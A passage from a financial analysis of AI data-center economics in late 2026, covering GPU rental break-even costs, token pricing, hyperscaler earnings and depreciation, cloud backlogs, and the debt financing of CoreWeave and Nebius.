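| Total | | $13.7 billion |

At $4 the landlord loses about $1.4 billion a year, and it needs $4.44 to break even. This leaves out staff, repairs and taxes, which would make the loss larger. But it also includes a 7% charge on the full $60 billion every year, although the owner would be paying some of the debt back. With equal yearly repayments, as on a mortgage, the yearly total drops to $12.2 billion and the break-even rent to $3.94. Ibarra and colleagues' own cost model gives $3.57 per GPU-hour for an owner of Vera Rubin. Four dollars is therefore close to the break-even rent, and small changes in the assumptions can turn the landlord's profit into a loss.

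Doubling the price of electricity would add only 17 cents to the hourly break-even rent, because electricity costs little compared with the chips. A shortage of power still limits how many chips a company can run. The equipment's useful life affects the rent far more. If it lasts three years instead of five, the landlord needs $6.16 an hour to break even. The cost of capital matters almost as much. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. At 15%, the break-even rent would be $5.99.

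Current rents are well above all of these figures. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports two estimates of the hourly rent for a B200, a Blackwell GPU, in early December 2026. The data firm Ornn put it at $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62. For the newer B300, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $10.85. The table below applies these rents to the same gigawatt, still assuming that every chip is rented all year. The last column subtracts only electricity, to show how quickly the owner recovers the original $60 billion.

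| Rent per GPU-hour | Yearly income | Income minus $13.7 billion of costs | Years to recover $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 (assumed) | $12.4 billion | −$1.4 billion | 5.1 |
| $6.62 (B200, SemiAnalysis) | $20.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 3.0 |
| $8.92 (B200, Ornn) | $27.6 billion | $13.9 billion | 2.2 |
| $10.85 (B300, EconoTimes) | $33.5 billion | $19.8 billion | 1.8 |

For a landlord, Huang's claim looks right at late-2026 rents. Even at the lower of the two B200 rents, the site would break even with a third of its chips idle. The table may understate the landlord's income, because it applies the rents of older chips to a site full of Vera Rubin machines, which do more work per hour and should cost more to rent.

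But these are prices for renting at short notice. A landlord with a long contract gets the rent it agreed when it signed, which could be much lower. Rents can also fall within the life of a chip. A gigawatt that opened in January 2027 and earned $8.92 an hour would have recovered less than half of its cost by January 2028, which is as far as Kress's forecast of a shortage extends. In an early sign of slack, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe some AI startups have committed to more servers than they can use. For now, the startups pay the rent whether or not they use the servers, but they compete with the landlords for new tenants when they sublet.

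At Computex, Huang said that whether a site pays off depends on how soon it comes online, its throughput, its reliability and how long it stays useful. At $8.92 an hour, each month that a finished gigawatt goes without a power connection costs the owner about $2.3 billion in lost rent.

### Getting the money back in a year

At the end of the August call, Huang made a much stronger claim. He said he had "heard the other day" that investors in $50 billion data centers now get their capital back in less than a year (his phrase was "return on investment capital"). He didn't say who had told him or what kind of company it applied to.

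The claim can't be true of a landlord renting out a whole new site. To bring in $60 billion in a year, the landlord would have to earn $19.41 per GPU-hour, before costs and with no chip idle. If the site costs $50 billion, the figure is still $16.17. The highest rent reported for Blackwell chips in late 2026 was SpaceX's, which had dropped from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

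It comes closer to the truth if one counts only the chips. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) says that at December rents cloud companies recover their investment in chips in about nine months. At $8.92 an hour, nine months of rent comes to roughly $59,000, which might pay for a Blackwell GPU but not for its share of the building, networking and power supply. A gigawatt of Blackwell contains $25 billion of Nvidia equipment. If the site holds the same 353,000 GPUs, it takes in $27.6 billion a year at $8.92 an hour and recovers the equipment's cost in 11 months. At the $6.38 that Ornn recorded three months earlier, close to the time Huang was speaking, recovery would have taken 15 months. So someone could have told him in good faith about a cloud company that had bought Blackwell chips early and was renting them out at high prices. A buyer of Vera Rubin, which costs $40 billion per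 gigawatt, would need considerably longer at the same rents.

The remark fits a seller of tokens better. With the CoreWeave throughput at 300 tokens per second per user, a gigawatt would bring in $60 billion a year if it sold all its output at just under $20 per million tokens. If customers also pay for input at a quarter of the output price, the output price needed falls to $6.58, or about $11 at 60% utilization. Those prices are within the range on Huang's list. In an earlier announcement of benchmark results, Nvidia was even more optimistic, saying that $5 million invested in a GB200 system generates $75 million in revenue from DeepSeek R1 tokens. Even if that revenue were spread evenly over ten years, it would cover the $5 million in eight months.

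The weakest part of such sums is the price they assume. Anybody can download DeepSeek R1 and run it, so a company selling its tokens at many times their cost would soon have competitors. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a company running open models on rented chips pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilization. A frontier lab can charge far more because nobody else has its model, but that model is probably larger than R1 and so produces fewer tokens per megawatt. The lab also has to pay for training before it can sell any tokens.

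Most labs don't own their data centers, either. If a lab rents a GPU for $9 an hour and earns $20 an hour from it, the data center's owner still needs more than two years to recover its investment, and the lab has invested nothing in the building. The payback period falls below a year only when the lab's revenue is compared with the owner's investment. That comparison makes sense for a company like Google, which can be both lab and owner, and for the two parties combined, but neither a lab that rents nor the owner gets that return on its own.

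### Cheaper tokens

The calculations for token sellers all assume a constant token price, but Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. His data come partly from Silicon Data, whose *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* blends the prices of frontier and open models into one figure per million tokens.

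Phillips concludes that the cost of providing AI increasingly exceeds what companies can charge for it. Rising chip rents and falling token prices alone don't establish this, because the number of tokens a GPU-hour produces can change. If a chip's rent rises by 40%, as the B200's did in three months by Ornn's measure, and the price of tokens falls by 20%, a lab needs 75% more tokens from each hour to keep the same ratio of income to rent. Software improvements can be larger than that. In his keynote, Huang showed an example of new software raising an existing system's speed from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. Patel says that the cost of AI output of equal quality falls about sixtyfold each year, mostly because the models become more efficient.

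Whether cheaper tokens bring in more money depends on how many more tokens people buy. A lab that sells a quadrillion tokens a year at $10 per million takes in $10 billion. If it halves the price and sells 50% more tokens, its income falls to $7.5 billion. If it sells twice as many, its income stays at $10 billion, and if it sells three times as many, its income rises to $15 billion. After a 90% price cut, it would have to sell ten times as many tokens to keep its income at $10 billion.

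Profit is even harder to maintain. If each million tokens costs the lab $4 to make, its initial profit is $6 billion. Once the price falls to $5, the lab makes only $1 per million tokens, so it would have to sell six times as many to make the same profit. If its costs halve along with the price, doubling the volume is enough. So the owner of a data center should care about Nvidia's claims on cost per token even when it has plenty of customers.

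Optimists cite William Stanley Jevons, the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. Phillips accepts that token use is likewise growing as tokens get cheaper, but replies that investors care about dollars. He writes that usage has surged in 2026 while spending has slowed sharply. If he means that spending is growing more slowly, then usage is still rising faster than prices are falling, but by a smaller margin than before. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, told him that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model now handles much of the work. That is bad news for the labs, because one would expect the heaviest users to be the first to find new uses for cheaper tokens.

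Patel expects the opposite in the long run. He argues that demand will always outgrow the supply of compute because each new model can do many more kinds of useful work than the last. A discussion on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum for investment professionals, makes the more modest point that falling token prices don't have to mean weak demand, and that the thing to watch is elasticity, or how strongly volume responds to price. Spending data so far suggests that the response is strong, but weaker than it was.

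Strong demand doesn't help a site that is already full unless its owner installs better machines, and even those may not raise its income if prices fall. Suppose Nvidia's figures are right, an owner replaces GB300 machines with Vera Rubin, and competition forces sellers to pass the whole saving on to customers. The site then makes 30 times as many tokens and sells each at one thirty-fifth of the old price, so its income falls by 14%. An owner who keeps the old machines earns far less, selling the same number of tokens as before at the new price.

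## Amazon, Microsoft and Google: renting out compute

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had sites, power and customers before the compute shortage began, so if compute turns into revenue for anyone, it should for them. On Nvidia's August call, Kress used their faster growth and wider margins as her main evidence. She put the cloud industry's backlog of signed but undelivered contracts at more than $2 trillion. She also expected the five largest hyperscalers to raise capital expenditure from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

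Kress also announced a new order from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which will install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. At the number of GPUs per gigawatt that Nvidia gave for the Portsmouth campus, they would require 5.7 gigawatts of data center capacity. If they were all Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia would take in about $227 billion.

The cloud companies' accounts show whether compute has already brought in revenue and profit, while orders, backlog and spending plans show only what the companies and their customers expect.

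### Results for the September quarter

AWS grew by 39% over the year to the September quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Amazon (2026). Its growth in the June quarter was 37% (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose from 43% to 48%, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled. The table combines the companies' releases, including Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, with press reports, chiefly *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) and *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍奕龙, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure.

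| September quarter, 2026 | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $46.0 billion (AWS) | $33.2 billion (Azure) | $30.7 billion (Google Cloud) |
| Growth over a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Operating margin | 38.7% (AWS) | 49.8% (whole company) | 36.2% (Google Cloud) |
| Operating margin a year earlier | 34.5% | 48.9% | 23.7% |
| Capital expenditure | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion |
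| Yearly depreciation that this spending will cause (estimate) | $12 billion | $7 billion | $8 billion |
| Capital expenditure expected for 2026 | $220 billion | $170 billion | $200 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | Positive for the year to June 2027, by its own forecast | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |

Kress was right about revenue, and the September figures are even better than those she had in August. She was also right about margins at AWS and Google Cloud, although AWS's margin was slightly higher in the June quarter, at about 39%. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Google runs much of its AI on chips it designed, so its results support Huang's claim more strongly for compute in general than for Nvidia's GPUs.

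Microsoft's margins are weaker support. The company does not publish Azure's profit, and its operating margin covers everything from office software to the Xbox. 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%* (2026) reports that gross profit grew by about 17% while revenue grew by 19%. Gross margin therefore slipped by about a point, to 67.8%. Data center costs, including chip depreciation, reduce gross profit. Microsoft's operating margin widened because other expenses, such as salaries and marketing, grew more slowly than revenue.

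Amazon and Microsoft both said that customers wanted more compute than they could supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast. (Nvidia's new order would account for less than half of the chips installed at that pace. Amazon also makes its own AI chips, called Trainium, which it plans to offer outside AWS by the end of 2027.) Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The growth of both companies' cloud businesses makes these statements easy to believe, although executives who are spending this much have a strong incentive to make them.

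Azure's growth sped up that quarter even though some of the capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies arrived late. According to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), Hood credited engineers who had freed up capacity on existing processors and storage, and better prices than expected for tokens from the best models. So Azure's growth can speed up even when new compute is late, as long as customers are waiting and Microsoft can get more out of the compute it has. It might have grown faster still if the late capacity had arrived on time.

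### Spending now and revenue later

Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital projects in a quarter when AWS took in $46.0 billion. Much of what Amazon paid for that quarter was not yet earning anything, and it had hardly reduced Amazon's profit, because a company starts to charge depreciation on a machine only when it puts the machine into service. The $30 billion difference is therefore not a loss at AWS, and AWS's 38.7% margin does not measure the return on the new spending.

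The depreciation estimates in the table are based on Hood's remark that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips. They assume that all three companies divide their spending that way, and that they write off the short-lived part over five years and the rest over 25, so each dollar spent leads to 16 cents of depreciation a year. On those assumptions, Amazon's spending in the September quarter will reduce its profit by about $3 billion a quarter once everything is running. Four quarters of spending at that rate would reduce it by $12 billion a quarter, compared with AWS's current operating income of $17.8 billion. AWS would not bear all of this, because some of the money goes on warehouses, robots and satellites, but its revenue still has to grow a good deal to keep its profit at the current level.

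A fairer comparison is between current revenue growth and capital expenditure about a year earlier. Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025 was $128 billion. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $13 billion between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, or $52 billion at an annual rate. That is about 40 cents of new yearly revenue for each dollar spent. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the September quarter of 2025. If Microsoft spent at that rate for a full year, Azure's growth comes to 31 cents per dollar. The same calculation gives 65 cents for Google Cloud.

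These ratios are crude because they include spending unrelated to the cloud and exclude capacity the companies rented from neoclouds, and because some of the growth came from higher prices. Still, 31 to 65 cents is well above 16 cents of depreciation, which leaves some money for electricity, staff and interest. Huang's claim has held so far for these three companies.

Huang's claim will hold slightly less well for Amazon if Jassy's forecast is right. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% on current annual revenue of $184 billion would add about $74 billion, or 33 cents for each dollar of the $220 billion that Amazon is spending in 2026. That would still be a good result, but Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

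Meanwhile, free cash flow has fallen faster than profits have grown. Amazon's dropped from $11.2 billion in 2025 to $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March 2026 and minus $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September, even though cash from operations had risen by 29% in a year. Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of new shares in June to pay for data centers, and expects to spend $300 billion in 2027. When the companies published their September results, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading and Amazon's by 7%, while Microsoft's rose. Unlike Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were spending more cash than they generated, though investors also had other complaints about them, including slower growth in Google's search business and weak sales in Amazon's shops.

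### Does a chip last four years or six?

The estimate of 16 cents depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to last, which the companies decide, subject to their auditors. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips, rents them out for $45 billion a year and pays $10 billion a year to run them.

| | Company assumes six years | Company assumes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $16.7 billion | $25 billion |
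| Yearly profit, years 1 to 4 | $18.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly profit, years 5 and 6, if the chips still earn full rent | $18.3 billion | $35 billion |
| Write-off after year 4, if the chips are then worthless | $33.3 billion | None |
| Total profit if the chips last six years | $110 billion | $110 billion |
| Total profit if the chips last four years | $40 billion | $40 billion |

The assumed lifespan of the hardware doesn't change a company's cash or total profit. But over the first four years, a company that assumes six years reports almost twice as much profit as one that assumes four, and nobody can yet tell which assumption is right.

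If Kress is right, the five largest hyperscalers will spend about $2.1 trillion across 2026 and 2027. If three-quarters of that goes to short-lived assets, yearly depreciation on them will be about $263 billion with a six-year life and $394 billion with a four-year life. The $131 billion difference is larger than the combined operating income of AWS and Google Cloud, which was about $116 billion a year at the September quarter's rate.

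In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that the hyperscalers should depreciate their servers over fewer years because Nvidia brings out new products every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. At the start of 2025, Amazon had cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its own to five and a half. Microsoft and Alphabet were using six.

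Nvidia argues that its chips have long useful lives. Kress called them "fungible and durable", meaning that an owner can move them from one customer or type of work to another. Huang said that a system that can run every kind of model stays useful for longer, because the owner doesn't have to guess which kind will succeed. A chip that is too slow to train the newest model can still run an older model to answer customers' questions.

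The rental market supports Nvidia's position for now. The A100 came out in 2020, and its rental price was still rising in May 2026, so anyone who wrote off an A100 over four years was too pessimistic. But the A100 has aged during a shortage, when customers took whatever chips they could get. The hyperscalers are also buying far more chips now than they did in 2020, so in 2031 they will have to find customers for a much larger stock of old chips.

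When chips are scarce, owners keep old ones running, but a shortage of power may make it worth scrapping chips that still work, because they take up power that better chips could use. Equipping a gigawatt with Vera Rubin costs $40 billion, or about $10.8 billion a year with five-year depreciation and a 7% cost of capital. If the old chips on the site bring in $10 billion a year, replacing them doesn't quite pay when the new ones earn twice as much, but it clearly pays when they earn three times as much. Kress said that the Portsmouth site could go through "multiple upgrade cycles" in 20 years. Three cycles would mean new chips every six to seven years, and five would mean new chips every four.

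The evidence so far favors five or six years over four, but all of it comes from a period when chips were hard to get.

### How much of the backlog comes from two labs

Kress's figure of more than $2 trillion is plausible. Microsoft's release gives a commercial backlog of $677 billion, and Jassy gave $578 billion for AWS. *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) reports $664 billion for Oracle, a software company that now rents out AI compute on a large scale. Those three add up to $1.9 trillion, without counting Google and the neoclouds. Not all of it is for AI, since Microsoft's figure includes subscriptions to its office software.

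OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the rest. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) takes the figures in its title from a tracker of signed contracts for AI compute. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including optional amounts, and leaves out ordinary cloud business, so 89% is too high for the backlog as a whole. Its figures for individual suppliers allow a better estimate.

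| | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion | about $300 billion (all OpenAI) | 45% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | about $295 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $578 billion | $248 billion | 43% |

These shares are approximate too, because the cloud providers have already delivered part of the contracts and may not count optional amounts in their backlogs. Even if the true share were only a third, two young companies would account for more than $600 billion of the three backlogs.

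Much of the recent growth in backlog also comes from them. Microsoft's backlog rose by 73% in a year, or about $286 billion, and OpenAI signed a single contract for $250 billion in October 2025. The September quarter had no comparable deal, and the value of Microsoft's new commercial orders fell by 12% from a year earlier.

A backlog is safer if the customer has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic has made such take-or-pay commitments to three cloud companies, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes Microsoft a minimum of $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion. But the clouds have to spend first, because Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic can also end the contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for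 most of OpenAI's contracts.

Contracted revenue also depends on the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but many of its own customers can cut their use with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The cloud providers therefore have long contracts with a customer whose own income is much less certain than the payments it has promised.

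Cloud companies' shares can fall on news about OpenAI's revenue. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, compared with the $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier. The difference came from how sales through cloud partners were counted, and OpenAI had not lost any customers. Oracle's shares nevertheless fell 6% and CoreWeave's 8% that day (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026).

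Amazon is also exposed to Anthropic as a shareholder, so if Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose rent and investment gains at the same time. In the June quarter, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income, almost twice its operating income, mostly because its stake in Anthropic rose in value. None of that other income came from renting out compute, so operating income is the better test of Huang's claim.

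### Meta and the advertising route

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, spends on the same scale but uses much of its compute in its own products. It expects capital expenditure of up to $145 billion in 2026, Herrera reports, and its quarterly free cash flow has turned negative. At 16 cents per dollar, that spending will add about $23 billion a year to its depreciation. Instead of renting most of these machines out by the hour, Meta uses them to choose posts and advertisements, and it earns more only if people stay longer or click more and advertisers pay more as a result.

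Google uses compute in both ways, and its results show how loose that connection can be. Its cloud revenue rose by 103%, but its search revenue rose by only 12%, down from 17% in the June quarter and 19% in the March quarter. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that AI was driving the fastest growth in search queries for five years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks grew by 8% and the price of a click by 4%, which together come to about 12%. Answering the extra queries took computing, but they did not bring in advertising money at the same rate. One explanation is that an AI answer gives the reader less reason to click on anything.

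Without AI, Google might have lost those searches to a chatbot. If so, the compute protected revenue Google already had, which can be worth a lot but doesn't appear as growth. Outsiders can't measure that effect, and the revenue Meta gets from its compute is hard to measure too. A company that rents out chips can see exactly how much rent it loses when one sits idle. Meta can test better recommendations on some users, but it can't easily tell how much of its advertising revenue comes from its last $10 billion of chips.

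Meta is also a customer of the cloud providers. It ranks fourth on AIStockWire's list of buyers, with $65.2 billion of compute contracts, and Amazon named it among the companies that had signed new AWS agreements. Some of the cloud providers' revenue therefore depends on Meta's advertising sales.

### The Bank of England's warning

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers with their own cash, but they now also borrow heavily. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. That is a little over a third of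 their capital expenditure of nearly $800 billion, so most of the money still comes from other sources, mainly their existing businesses.

The Bank also estimated the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of the total is the future cost of purchases the companies already plan to make, and the figure is not a forecast of losses. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and quotes the Bank's description of the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

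The warning doesn't apply equally to all of them. Microsoft expects to cover its spending from its own operations. Amazon and Alphabet currently do not, but both have large profits from other businesses. Neoclouds have no such businesses and borrow at much higher rates. If its compute customers stopped paying, a hyperscaler would probably survive, but it would order fewer chips.

How quickly Alphabet could cut back depends on what it has already promised. Rijo reports that its latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. That is almost nine years of Google Cloud's revenue at its present rate. Alphabet can cancel plans it hasn't signed, but it will owe much of the $1.08 trillion even if compute stops bringing in more revenue.

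## CoreWeave and other specialist clouds: compute on borrowed money

Neoclouds have no other business to help pay for their machines, so they borrow heavily, and the rent they collect from customers has to cover interest before shareholders earn anything.

Even so, neoclouds are growing quickly. On Nvidia's August call, Kress expected them to have 8 gigawatts of installed capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Nvidia can take in $25 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell, so the extra 5 gigawatts would be worth about $125 billion to the company. Neoclouds have little trouble finding customers. Kress's statement that every cloud was fully using its Nvidia chips applied to them too, and Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, described his capacity as sold out. CoreWeave therefore has the unmet demand that Huang's claim requires,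 but it still loses money.

### Borrowing against a contract

A lab or a hyperscaler first signs a contract to rent thousands of chips for several years. The neocloud takes that contract to lenders, who care mainly about whether the customer will pay. The neocloud then borrows the money, buys and installs the chips, and begins to charge rent once the customer accepts the machines. The rent goes first to power and staff, then to the lenders, and whatever is left goes to shareholders.

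Suppose the neocloud buys the same $100 machine, which rents for $30 a year, costs $4 a year to run and lasts five years. It puts in $20 of its own money and borrows the other $80, which it repays in five equal yearly installments.

| Over five years | Loan at 8% | Loan at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $150.00 | $150.00 |
| Power and staff | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Depreciation | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Operating profit | $30.00 | $30.00 |
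| Interest | $19.20 | $38.40 |
| Left for shareholders, before tax | $10.80 | −$8.40 |

Both columns have the same machine, tenant and revenue. At 8% interest, the lenders earn almost twice as much as the shareholders, and above 12.5% the shareholders lose money.

Both rates are realistic for CoreWeave. Its debt costs 7.9% on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*), but some of its bonds have recently yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Lenders will accept a lower rate when they have a claim on a particular contract and its chips than when they have only the company's general promise to pay. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, said the company would raise new debt tied to a set of contracts and would not issue more unsecured debt at current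 yields.

Even at 8%, the machine makes a small loss in its first year, when operating profit is $6 and interest is $6.40. By the fifth year, interest falls to $1.28. A company that keeps adding machines always has many in their first year, so it can report losses for a long time even if every contract will eventually make money. This is the most favorable explanation of CoreWeave's results.

### Revenue without profit

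The table compares CoreWeave's latest quarter with the same quarter of 2025 and with Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam. The figures come from CoreWeave's 2025 release, Global Data Center Hub, Wheatley and 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

| September quarter | CoreWeave, 2025 | CoreWeave, 2026 | Nebius, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365 million | $3,661 million | $981 million |
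| Operating profit | $52 million | $207 million | $50 million |
| Interest | $311 million | $846 million | $113 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million | $38 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 23% | 11% |

CoreWeave's revenue grew by 168% in a year and its interest by 172%, so growth has not made the debt easier to service. Interest takes about the same share of CoreWeave's revenue as of the rent in the example's first year, but operating profit is 20% of the rent in the example and less than 6% of CoreWeave's revenue. New loans therefore explain only part of CoreWeave's loss. To cover its present interest, the company would need about four times its current operating margin.

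*CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". In the September quarter, adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock compensation and some other costs, covered 45% of CoreWeave's interest expense. The midpoints of its forecasts for the December quarter imply an improvement to about 72%.

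Higher prices explain much of the improvement. CoreWeave's revenue rose by 42% between the June and September quarters. Its running capacity grew from 1.5 gigawatts at the end of June to 1.7 at the end of September, but The Energy Mag reports that nearly 0.5 of the 1.5 gigawatts had come online during the June quarter. Average running capacity therefore rose by about 28% between the two quarters, and revenue per gigawatt by about 11%.

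CoreWeave's revenue per gigawatt was still only about $9 billion at an annual rate. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin rented at December's B200 prices would bring in $20 billion or more. Older chips and machines that had just started running explain some of the difference, but long contracts signed at lower prices probably explain much of it. If rents stay high, CoreWeave can charge more as those contracts expire. If rents fall first, the contracts will protect it for a while, but it will have missed most of the boom.

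CoreWeave also has contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of power, about 2.9 gigawatts more than it is using. Filling the unused capacity with Vera Rubin machines would mean paying Nvidia about $116 billion, and CoreWeave already owes $46.9 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $37 billion to $39 billion, nearly three times its expected revenue.

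Customers now provide some of this money by paying in advance. In the September quarter, payments to CoreWeave for service not yet delivered rose by $2.1 billion. Without that increase, its operations would have used more cash than they brought in. Intrator expected another $9 billion or so of prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Global Data Center Hub calls this the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise, unless it gives discounts in return. But a prepayment is a debt that CoreWeave repays in compute. It doesn't count as revenue until CoreWeave delivers the service, and by then the company may have spent the cash on chips.

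Intrator also said that most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 will come from prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Some of the money CoreWeave spends on Nvidia's chips may therefore come from Nvidia.

### A few large customers

CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from about $104 billion three months earlier. That is about nine years of revenue at the current rate, but much of it depends on a few buyers. Microsoft provided 62% of revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing. By the end of September 2025, CoreWeave had signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta, together equal to about two-thirds of its backlog at the time.

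These customers differ in how reliably they can pay. Microsoft and Meta can pay from the profits of other businesses, while OpenAI still depends partly on its investors. CoreWeave's shares fell after October's news about OpenAI's revenue, which shows how closely investors connect the two companies. CoreWeave also can't easily raise prices for a customer that provides so much of its income, and Microsoft could build more of its own capacity instead of renting it.

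Nebius has a similar customer list. Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025) describes a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion and a five-year contract with Meta worth $3 billion. By August 2026, Nebius had more than $40 billion in customer commitments, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). The two contracts equal about half of that $40 billion.

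Nebius's newer contracts look better than CoreWeave's average. In the June quarter, Nebius signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each, with prepayments covering 50% to 60% of the required capital expenditure. It expected them to bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt. If that is a yearly figure, it is more than twice what CoreWeave earns per megawatt and matches the B200 rents of late 2026. The prepayments may help explain why Nebius spends a smaller share of its revenue on interest.

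But Nebius is expanding even faster for its size. It expects to spend about $27 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). In August it forecast 2026 revenue of $3 billion to $3.4 billion. It also aims to have 5 gigawatts of power under contract by the end of the year, more than CoreWeave had in September. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) reports that Nebius expects to break even by the end of 2027. To do so, it has to get its new data centers running roughly on schedule, because it owes interest on borrowed money whether or not a site has power.

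### What old chips earn

If a customer leaves, whether the lenders are repaid depends on what someone else will pay for the same chips. Kress told investors that Nvidia's compute is "financeable" partly because it is fungible and durable.

Rents in 2026 went the way she would have hoped.

| Chip | Announced | January to May 2026 | September quarter | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | Up nearly 15% | Up 30% to 50% on the June quarter (CoreWeave) | |
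| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | Up 20% | Up 30% to 50% on the June quarter (CoreWeave) | |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | | $6.38 an hour in early September (Ornn) | $8.92 (Ornn) or $6.62 (SemiAnalysis) |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | | | $10.85 (EconoTimes) |

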